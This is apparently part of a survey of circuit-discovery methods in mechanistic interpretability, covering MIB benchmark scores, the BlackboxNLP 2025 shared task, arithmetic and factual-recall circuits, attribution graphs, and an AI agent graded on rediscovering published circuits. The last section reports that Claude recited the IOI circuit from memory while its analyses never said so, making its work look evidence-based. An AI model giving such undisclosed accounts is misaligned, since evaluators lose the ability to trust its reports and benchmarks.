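Most of the evidence comes from MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues with four tasks. They chose IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits because many researchers had studied them, and MCQA and ARC because hardly anyone had. MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt. For example, the prompt states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) is a collection of school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part.

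Teams search for circuits on training prompts, tune their methods on a validation set, and can try them on a public test set. They upload their circuits to enter the leaderboard, and the benchmark's software scores the circuits on private prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,000 prompts in each IOI test set but only 50 in each MCQA test set, so small differences in MCQA scores mean little.

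GPT-2 small gets at most 10 percent right on every task except IOI, so MIB uses it only for IOI. The harder tasks need the three newer models: Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Llama gets at least 79 percent right on every task except IOI, where it gets 71 percent.

MIB's main measure of how well a circuit matches the model is the circuit-model distance, or CMD. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges up to all of them. The software computes the faithfulness f of each circuit, joins the results into a curve, and measures the area between that curve and a perfect score of 1:

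CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the share of edges the circuit may contain, and C_k is the circuit the method returns at that size. A CMD of 0 is best. An f of 1.2 raises CMD as much as an f of 0.8, because both differ from the model by the same amount. A second measure, CPR, is the area under f, so outperforming the model raises the score.

This calculation gives large circuits most of the weight. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to half of the model's edges, so the distance from 1 stays at 1, and the distance then falls in a straight line to 0. The two halves of the range contribute 0.5 and 0.25, so the CMD is 0.75, which is exactly what random circuits score on IOI in GPT-2 small. Now suppose the circuits recover nothing up to 2 percent of the edges but match the model perfectly from 5 percent on. The CMD is then about 0.03, the same as several leading methods. The published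 IOI circuit has about 3 percent of the edges, so CMD is a poor guide to whether a method can find a circuit that small.

### The same task in other models

MIB's IOI scores show what happens when only the model changes:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
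| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

EAP-IG-inputs, the version from Hanna and colleagues' 2024 paper, blends inputs, while EAP-IG-activations blends activations inside the model. UGS learns which edges to keep, much like edge pruning. Information flow routes measures how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, without intervening on the model.

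Exact edge patching measures the effect of each edge, which EAP only estimates. It has the best score in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen its score is much closer to that of random circuits than to that of EAP-IG. It also does badly on InterpBench, which uses a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Its area under the ROC curve there is 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores, so it tends to rank edges outside the true circuit above edges inside it.

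Mueller and colleagues warn that exact patching may have done poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests one edge at a time, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many edges at once. But EAP has the same limitation and does far better in Qwen. Nobody knows how much of the drop would disappear with more examples. Exact patching was too slow to run on Gemma or Llama, so the table lacks its scores for the models where they would be most useful.

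EAP also did worse in Qwen, but it recovered in the two larger models. Part of that dip may come from the implementation, since *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) ran EAP on the same model with MIB's IOI prompts and got a better score, 0.05 instead of 0.15. Information flow routes gets steadily worse from GPT-2 small to Llama, and it scores worse than random in the two largest models. However, its GPT-2 score would already have given a researcher little reason to choose it.

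The two EAP-IG variants barely change across the four models. Seth and colleagues found something similar when they ran EAP-IG on IOI and greater-than in six model families, keeping 70 percent of the model's components in each circuit, as in their other experiments. With patching, faithfulness was at least 0.91 in all 12 cases. But when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the IOI scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2 to 1.00 in Phi-2, a model of similar size. The Gemma-2 circuit scored 1.00 with patching, but it was only 1.2 times as good as a random circuit of the same size.

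### Other tasks in the same model

Llama is the only model in MIB that covers all four tasks, so its scores show the effect of changing the task alone:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
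| EAP with averages | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

EAP and the two EAP-IG variants tie at 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on ARC-Challenge they score 0.18, 0.22 and 0.37 (lower is better). Someone choosing between them by the GPT-2 result would have no reason to avoid the one that does twice as badly as the best on ARC-Challenge. The GPT-2 test has become too easy to separate good methods. The three also tie on IOI in Llama, so moving to a newer, bigger model isn't enough to separate them if the task is still IOI.

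The ties don't show that anyone has overfitted a method to IOI, because no method was clearly ahead to begin with. The results for "EAP with averages", which uses average activations instead of counterfactual ones, come closer to a reversal. On IOI in GPT-2 small it scores 0.29, about ten times as far from the model as the EAP-IG variants. On ARC-Challenge it beats both variants, although its lead over EAP-IG-inputs is only 0.02.

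The task alone can't explain the spread either. EAP and both EAP-IG variants also tie on ARC-Easy in Gemma, at 0.04. On ARC-Easy, EAP-IG-activations does badly only in Llama, where it scores 0.30. EAP's advantage on multiple-choice questions is also specific to Llama, since at least one EAP-IG variant beats it on MCQA in both Qwen and Gemma. MCQA and ARC share a format, so Llama's three multiple-choice columns aren't independent tests of the same conclusion.

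There is also good evidence that methods that do well on GPT-2 do well elsewhere, most of it from EAP-IG-inputs. It is never more than 0.05 behind the best method in MIB's 11 combinations of model and task, and Mueller and colleagues rate it the best on average. Saurez and colleagues compared it with EAP and a new method of their own on IOI, subject-verb agreement and MCQA in four models, leaving out MCQA in GPT-2 small because that model has no circuit for it. EAP-IG-inputs had the lowest CMD (the distance between circuit and model), or tied for it, in all 11 cases. The new method runs the right and wrong answers through the model without a prompt and looks for components whose activity lines up with the difference between the two. Its CMD on IOI was 0.06 in GPT-2 small, twice EAP's, but it matched EAP in the two largest models.

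The IOI test also filters out weak methods reasonably well. Node-level versions of attribution patching, which keep or drop whole components, were far behind both on IOI in GPT-2 small, where they scored 0.27 and 0.38, and on ARC-Challenge, where they scored 0.67 and 0.69. This may be partly because MIB counts every outgoing edge of a component towards the circuit's size, so node-level circuits are hard to keep small.

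A method can also do well on the harder tasks without being tested on GPT-2 first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports MIB scores for RelP, another attribution method, on all five Llama columns. RelP had the best CMD on three and the second-best on the other two. The comparison uses the older methods' published scores instead of new runs, so differences in implementation, like the one with EAP in Qwen, could affect it.

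CMD may make EAP-IG look more dependable than it is. Zheng and colleagues tested circuits the opposite way, by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how far accuracy fell. They used small sets of about 40 attention heads and individual MLP neurons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, removing the set chosen by exact patching lowered accuracy by 71 percent on average, although the result varied widely between runs. Removing the set chosen by the node-level version of EAP-IG lowered it by 0.2 percent. These results don't contradict EAP-IG's good CMD scores, because the two tests use different units and very different circuit sizes. But the finding that EAP-IG does well nearly everywhere is based on faithfulness averaged over mostly large circuits.

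### Ten behaviours in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small can't do the harder MIB tasks, but it can do enough simple ones for researchers to vary the task while keeping the model fixed. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used ACDC and EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on each of ten behaviours. Its faithfulness measure depends on the KL divergence from the full model, and the EAP-IG search stopped at 3,000 edges.

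| Behaviour | Edges needed by ACDC | Edges needed by EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached |
| Country capital | Not reached | Not reached |

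On the first three tasks, which are the usual test tasks, ACDC finds smaller circuits than EAP-IG but needs thousands of extra runs of the model. The same holds on five of the other seven, and the methods nearly tie on acronyms. The usual tasks therefore rank these two methods correctly, but they are less reliable for judging the size of the gap. Someone who had tested only greater-than would think the methods almost equal, while the gap on IOI is closer to the gap on most of the other tasks.

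Both methods failed on country capitals, as in "The capital of France is", although EAP-IG reached 0.92 with 3,000 edges when Khadka scored edges by KL divergence instead of the logit difference. ACDC never got above 0.72. This behaviour depends on recalling a fact, and it is the only one of the ten without a published sparse circuit. We'd expect this pattern if researchers publish circuits mainly for behaviours that their tools handle well. But one behaviour is very little evidence, and Khadka used only 20 pairs of prompts per behaviour.

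### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. The organisers asked for results on at least IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Qwen and MCQA in Qwen.

One entry shows how misleading a GPT-2 score can be. IPE (isolating path effects), a method from Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scores whole paths from the input to the output. Patching a single edge sends a change along every path that continues from it, so the edge's score combines their effects. IPE instead follows one path at a time. At each component on the path, it adds the incoming change to the component's normal input, reruns the component, and passes on only the resulting change in the component's output.

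A model has too many paths to test them all, so IPE builds paths backwards from the output and drops any partial path whose effect falls below a threshold. To fit MIB's format, it then scores each edge by summing the scores of all the paths that contain it.

IPE scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which tied for the best result. In Qwen, it scored 0.57 on IOI and 0.54 on MCQA. Random circuits score 0.72 and 0.73 on these, respectively. (The organisers' summary lists the 0.54 under arithmetic in Llama, but Brunello and colleagues report it for MCQA in Qwen and didn't test Llama.) Most of the drop in performance came from changing the model, since the task was IOI both times.

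Four methods, including exact edge patching, score 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. On the same task in Qwen, two of them still do well, scoring 0.01 and 0.02, but the other two do badly, scoring 0.49 and 0.57. A researcher could not have predicted this split from the GPT-2 scores. Both methods that fail on Qwen measure effects by direct intervention instead of estimating them with gradients, and direct intervention takes a lot of compute in a larger model.

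Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few edges in Qwen, which has many more layers than GPT-2 small and therefore many more possible paths. A search with a similar threshold covers a smaller share of them. A lower threshold might fix this, but in GPT-2 small the compute required already grew exponentially as they lowered it. If they are right, the idea behind IPE could work on models other than GPT-2, but the search would take too much compute to be practical.

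The other two teams built on EAP-IG and did well on both models. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept its edge scores but changed how they selected edges. MIB normally ranks edges for CMD by the size of their effect, whether they help or harm performance. One of the team's changes reserves a share of the circuit for edges that help. Another recalculates the scores on ten random resamples of the prompts and keeps only edges whose effect is consistently positive or consistently negative. These are the CMD scores on the validation sets when each change is used alone:

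| Model and task | Usual selection | Share reserved for helpful edges | Consistent edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, ARC-Easy | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

If the team had tested only on IOI in GPT-2 small, they would have adopted the reserved share, which nearly halves the CMD there but makes it worse in three of the other five cases. They would also have dropped the consistency filter, which more than doubles the CMD in GPT-2 small but gives the best result in the table for both IOI and MCQA in Gemma. The filter's effect seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

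Nikankin and colleagues found that the best share of helpful edges differed between models and tasks, so they tuned it for each combination. Even then, the version they chose for CMD beat the usual selection in only four of six cases on the public test sets, by at most 0.003. In the organisers' table, a version with all their changes scores 0.01 on IOI in Llama. On MCQA in the same model, it scores 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. With only 50 test questions, the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large.

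Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores from EAP, both EAP-IG variants and a version of edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. They searched for the best edge-pruning settings separately for each model and task, and say it is unclear how well the approach would work on other benchmarks or models.

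On the three required combinations, this entry and plain EAP-IG-inputs both had an average CMD of 0.03 on the private test sets. The entry had a higher CPR, 1.83 compared with 1.59. Since CPR is higher for circuits that outperform the model, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit is a better explanation. Arad and colleagues concluded that the competition had no clear winner and that the best method depended on the measure.

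The private test sets seem to rule out one simple kind of overfitting, which is dependence on particular names. The private IOI prompts use unfamiliar names, but the score of EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 small only went from 0.03 on the public set to 0.02 on the private one, and the ensemble's went from 0.02 to 0.03. Changes this small are probably noise, especially since Mondorf and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce the published baselines.

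### Choosing settings on GPT-2 and testing them elsewhere

The competition shows whether a team can make a method work on a new task, but not whether settings chosen on GPT-2 small would have worked there unchanged. To test that, researchers would have to tune a method on the familiar tasks, freeze its settings, and run it on others. The IPE experiments come close to this for a change of model, because the run on Qwen drew on experience with thresholds on IOI in GPT-2 small. However, they weren't meant to test transfer, and they included only one other model.

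Khadka tested transfer to new tasks more deliberately. MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small. At each step the policy can remove up to 30 edges, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It gets a reward for making the circuit smaller and a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained one policy on 12 sets of prompts, four each for IOI, greater-than and docstring, then froze it and ran it on the other seven of the ten behaviours in the table.

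The frozen policy transferred fairly well. Its circuit for gendered pronouns had a faithfulness of 0.997. On the two syllogism tasks, country capitals and multiple choice, faithfulness was between 0.83 and 0.87. A random circuit of the same size had a faithfulness of about 0. Earlier work had named important components for six of the seven behaviours, and the circuits contained all or nearly all of those components.

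Another comparison suggests that the policy had learned something general about pruning. Khadka trained it for another 80 rounds on each new behaviour, and trained a fresh policy on the same behaviour for 200 rounds. The fresh policies' circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, and on six of the seven behaviours they were no more faithful.

So a method fitted to the standard tasks can work on others. But for every new behaviour, EAP-IG first picks the 3,000 highest-scoring of about 32,000 edges, and the policy starts from those. On the held-out behaviours, those 3,000 edges already have a faithfulness of at least 0.92, so much of the transfer may be due to EAP-IG. The policy also makes several attempts and keeps the most faithful. The new behaviours are also fairly similar to the old ones. They all have one-token answers and are studied in GPT-2 small, and the multiple-choice prompts come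 from research into the model's bias towards certain answer positions, not its ability to answer questions.

Even a standard easy case can become hard in a different model. Khadka had to leave out induction, the simplest of the three reference behaviours. In GPT-2 small, the candidate set had to grow to about 16,000 edges, half the model, before it contained a faithful circuit. Three heads had been enough in the two-layer model that Conmy and colleagues used.

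## What do harder behaviours look like inside a model?

In all three reference behaviours, the answer is a single token, a short rule determines it, and a researcher can change it by replacing one token in the prompt. Much of what people use language models for lacks at least one of these traits. A few groups have traced such behaviours, including arithmetic, factual recall, multiple-choice questions and rhyming verse. They usually found some of the components involved before getting stuck, each at a different point.

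### Arithmetic

Wang and colleagues expected a model to develop discrete components for a task with a short rule. Arithmetic is a good test because children learn exact rules for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 8B and three other models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using only prompts that the model completed correctly. Llama's tokenizer treats every number from 0 to 1,000 as one token, so each prompt has four tokens.

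Circuit discovery went smoothly. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and several automatic methods also get almost perfect MIB scores on arithmetic in a Llama model of the same size. But the circuit includes most of the model's MLPs and doesn't explain how they subtract.

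The researchers patched single neurons and found that about 200 in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep the circuit faithful. That is still 3,200 neurons for each of the four operators, and roughly 45 percent of an operator's neurons matter for that operator alone. Plotting each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt revealed many simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is most active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

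Several neurons respond to 226 − 68. Each pushes the model slightly towards 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, where the researchers could examine earlier stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier algorithm.

They sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types of rule, then disabled one type at a time. On prompts that the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, a larger drop than on other prompts. Disabling neurons of several types, chosen to fit a particular prompt, lowered accuracy much more, so the neurons do cause the answers.

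The rules are less certain. The researchers devised the rule types by looking at plots, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between its most activating prompts and the rule's prompts exceeded 0.6. Some neurons fail to respond to prompts that their rule covers. The findings may also depend on the tokenizer, because a model that reads numbers digit by digit could more easily learn the column method taught in school.

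*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a more organised version in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Claude explains its answer as carrying the 1, which matches neither pathway. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where it helps predict a year from a volume number.

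A model may not follow the short, exact rule that people learn for a task, though what it does instead could still be called an algorithm. This weakens Wang and colleagues' reason for choosing algorithmic tasks, because the rule that makes a task simple for people may be little help in predicting which components to expect.

### Factual recall

Naming country capitals was the only behaviour in GPT-2 small on which both of Khadka's discovery methods failed. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a long project at Google DeepMind, had already studied a similar behaviour in Pythia 2.8B. It examined how the model completes prompts about 1,500 athletes, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with baseball, basketball or football.

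They chose factual recall because they expected it to involve superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. IOI has a single rule to learn, but there are always more facts to learn, so training pushes the model to compress them. Tracing a circuit backwards from the output works best in the opposite situation, when only a few components matter.

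This approach worked at the level of layers. The first two attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. MLPs 2 to 6 turn the name into a representation of the athlete's sport, and a small set of later heads moves the sport to the end of the prompt. This mostly agrees with *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). A simplified circuit, without attention after the first two layers, still picked the right sport 86 percent of the time.

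Nanda and colleagues then tried to explain how the five MLPs look up the sport. One hypothesis was that certain neurons detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together and output every fact the model has stored about him. If so, the neurons that matter for his sport should also matter for other facts about him, but the researchers found little correlation between the two. They also found that the MLPs build on one another's output, so the lookup takes more than one step.

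Another hypothesis was that the early MLPs scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, which later MLPs look up. Pure scrambling would hide the sport until the lookup, but a simple classifier could read the sport more accurately after each layer, including the layers that were supposed to be scrambling. The researchers think the hypothesis is partly true, but they could neither confirm nor rule out a weaker version.

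They suggest that the attempt failed because there may be nothing more to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you predict George Brett's sport, so the model has to store the two facts separately. A lookup table has no general rule, so there is little reason to expect meaningful steps between the name and the sport. Toy models trained on random labels were no easier to interpret, which fits this explanation, but failing to find structure is weak evidence that none exists.

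The circuit diagram is accurate and compact, but it doesn't explain how the model looks up the answer, which happens inside a box labelled "MLPs 2 to 6". Nanda and colleagues recommend studying how later layers use the facts these MLPs supply, rather than how the MLPs look them up. They expect most safety-relevant computation to happen in those later layers, but they didn't test this. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda calls fact lookup "cursed and complex". He also sees little value in more manual IOI-style work on small models, though he still favours circuit work on real tasks in larger ones.

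### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Small models can't answer multiple-choice questions well enough for anyone to trace how they do it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, therefore used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On the MMLU benchmark, it picked the right letter 68 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller model's score rose to 32 percent when the researchers used the text of the answers instead of the letters, so part of its problem was matching an answer to a letter.

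They studied only that matching step, and they used six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well because they assumed the circuit would be easier to find there. Under 1 percent of Chinchilla's components, 32 of its 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs, account for 80 percent of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Patching in all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question. These are only the last components in the circuit, and the researchers investigated the earlier ones much less thoroughly.

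The most interesting of the 45 are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it, much as the name movers copy "Mary". The researchers could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that the head attends to, say, the second option whatever its label.

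To test the guess, they changed the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute. The three dimensions apparently encode something about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

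Here circuit discovery produced a small set of components and a natural explanation of them that was only partly right. Testing on ordinary questions would not have exposed the error. The IOI circuit has the same weakness on sentences that repeat "Mary", but researchers already had a complete account of that circuit to test, whereas Lieberum and colleagues were still developing one. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects once they included indirect routes.

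### Reasoning, planning and refusal

For some behaviours, researchers can't easily write matched prompts or say which token to measure. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, which explain one prompt at a time and don't need a matched prompt. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, remove the weak contributions, and group similar features by hand. The graph is a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

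Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the intermediate step, although the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

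They also studied rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit" instead. Adding features for an arbitrary word in 25 other poems made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. The answer here is a whole line, and the model chooses the rhyme several tokens before writing it, so an experiment that measured only the next token could miss that choice.

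Refusal involved at least two mechanisms. When a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, features for specific dangers activate features for harmful requests in general, which lead to a refusal. When a user asks about an unfamiliar person, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and the model answers only if features for a familiar name suppress them. When the researchers activated features for known answers, the model invented a sport for a person it had no information about. But they needed unusually strong interventions, and some expected effects didn't appear, so they think they found only part of the mechanism.

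The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, which they describe as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. Wang and colleagues made much the same admission about IOI. The new method covers more interesting behaviours, but it has a streetlight effect too, and we don't know how the other three quarters of the prompts differ from the quarter that worked.

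Even a successful graph leaves a lot out. For one acronym, a graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70 for completeness, which measures how much of the important input to each node comes from features in the graph. Raising the score to 0.87 took 236 nodes. Other feature-based work has the same trade-off between readability and completeness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a faithfulness of only 0.21 for the feature circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted.

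Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if a representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model has to choose "an" over "a" before it can write "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and boosting such features in the mid-sized models corrected many of their mistakes.

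In couplets, though, they found little planning. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often chose a rhyme early, but seldom used it to choose the words leading up to it. Claude and Qwen are different models, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and the Qwen results are another reason not to treat the "rabbit" example as typical.

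### What the graphs leave out about attention

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended there. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the whole induction mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied "B" from the right option, but not how it picked that option.

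The IOI study, conversely, explained the attention heads but not the MLPs. A researcher who tested attribution graphs only on induction would have thought them useless, and one who tested IOI-style methods only on factual recall might have thought those methods useless too.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of the gap a few months later. It broke each head's attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In the "Sally" example, one group of heads moves information about "Aunt" to the name that follows it. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the first "Sally" made the model stop repeating the name and predict typical names for aunts instead. The two steps resemble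 induction in a two-layer model, but these heads match on meaning as well as on the exact preceding token.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features marking an answer as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. The researchers couldn't trace how the model computed that "1945" was correct, because much of the input came from activity their features didn't reproduce. Kamath and colleagues can explain why a head gives one token a high score, but they have no automatic way to find out what kept it from attending elsewhere. The later *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that also reads images, but it still treats attention as fixed.

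### Are these behaviours different in kind?

Each behaviour violates a different assumption, and the usual methods go wrong in different ways:

| Behaviour | Assumption that fails | What circuit discovery gives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | If a task has a short rule, the model follows it | A large, faithful circuit: most MLPs, or 3,200 neurons per operator |
| Factual recall | The steps between prompt and answer have a meaning | A compact circuit of layers that looks like an explanation; no account of the neurons |
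| Multiple choice | A component does the same job on other prompts | A compact set of final components whose apparent function is only partly right |
| Rhyming couplets | The computation serves the next token | Not tested; attribution graphs find planned words in about half of poems |
| Refusing to answer | The components that matter are the active ones | Not tested; researchers found the suppressed features by comparing graphs for known and unknown names |

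There is a good case that harder behaviours differ only in degree. In the first three rows, researchers found localised parts. Arithmetic needs only a few heads and 1.5 percent of the neurons in the later MLPs, recall has a clear sequence of stages, and the last step of multiple choice in Chinchilla depends on fewer than 1 percent of its heads and MLPs. On this view, the usual methods carry over to harder behaviours, but they are much better for finding where a computation happens than for explaining how it works. The same gap existed for greater-than.

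I find this convincing for the behaviours in the table, but they aren't a random sample of hard ones. Arithmetic, athletes' sports and multiple choice all have one-token answers, and the researchers made other choices that helped, such as using only prompts the model gets right or topics it knows well. Nanda and colleagues are the main exception, because they picked factual recall expecting its mechanism to be widely distributed. They located the lookup in five MLPs but failed to explain it, as we'd expect if easy-to-interpret tasks had made the methods look more powerful than they are. But this is a single case, and they deliberately chose facts with hardly any structure to discover.

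## Can AI research agents be graded on rediscovering published circuits?

The methods covered so far select a circuit's components, but a researcher still has to work out what each one does. Language models can now attempt this too, working as agents that repeatedly request an experiment, read the result and choose what to try next. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and can test causal claims. He added that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. An obvious check is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation.

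In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built an AI research agent and ran it on six published circuits. Four are in GPT-2 models: IOI, greater-than and acronyms in GPT-2 small, and the coloured-objects task in GPT-2 Medium. The other two are IOI in Pythia-160M and entity tracking (naming the contents of a given box) in LLaMA-7B. The agent did fairly well, but much of the paper is about why that result is hard to interpret.

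### The agent and its judge

The agent used Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 example prompts and the list of heads and MLPs in the circuit, and analysed one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, convert a component's output into scores for each token, and patch activations between prompts, including prompts it wrote itself. After each round of results, it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to test them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components with similar descriptions.

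As the judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. IOI in GPT-2 small has six published groups to choose from, but greater-than has only two, one containing all the heads and the other all the MLPs. An agent could therefore do well on greater-than by knowing little more than that heads move information and MLPs transform it.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a one-shot baseline, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results from the same tools and described the component without running more experiments. The baseline did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's extra experiments were of little use, or the grading didn't capture what they added.

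The second explanation is at least partly right. The agent concluded that head 9.9, one of the name movers in IOI, works only for human names and not, for example, for company names. The published description doesn't mention this, so the claim doesn't affect the agent's score, whether or not it is true. Haklay and colleagues consider the ability to test ideas on new prompts a key advantage of the agent, but their scoring can't reward it.

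### What Claude already knew

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiments or internet access. It named the original paper and recited the circuit. The printed part of its answer includes 16 of the 18 heads in their answer key, all in the right classes, and omits the two negative name movers. Claude also added a head that isn't in the circuit, listed a previous-token head again as a duplicate-token head, and described the task backwards in its working notes, with the repeated name as the right answer.

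GPT-5 also reproduced the circuit from memory, though less accurately. It wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic and mislabeled two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads. Memorization is less of a problem in a judge, which is supposed to have the answers.

Claude's output during the analysis gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, and it made errors on a circuit it could largely recite. One description from the one-shot baseline called head 9.9 a "name mover", the term that the IOI paper introduced, but otherwise a researcher who read only the output could easily have believed that Claude was working from the evidence alone. The instructions told Claude which layer and head it was analysing, which is all it would need to recall the published role.

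A model can also guess the answer without having memorised it. Claude said it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it often described a mechanism close to the published one. In one answer, it suggested a mechanism that anyone who has read a few circuit papers could reasonably guess: early heads link each object to its box, and later heads find the box in question and copy its object to the end.

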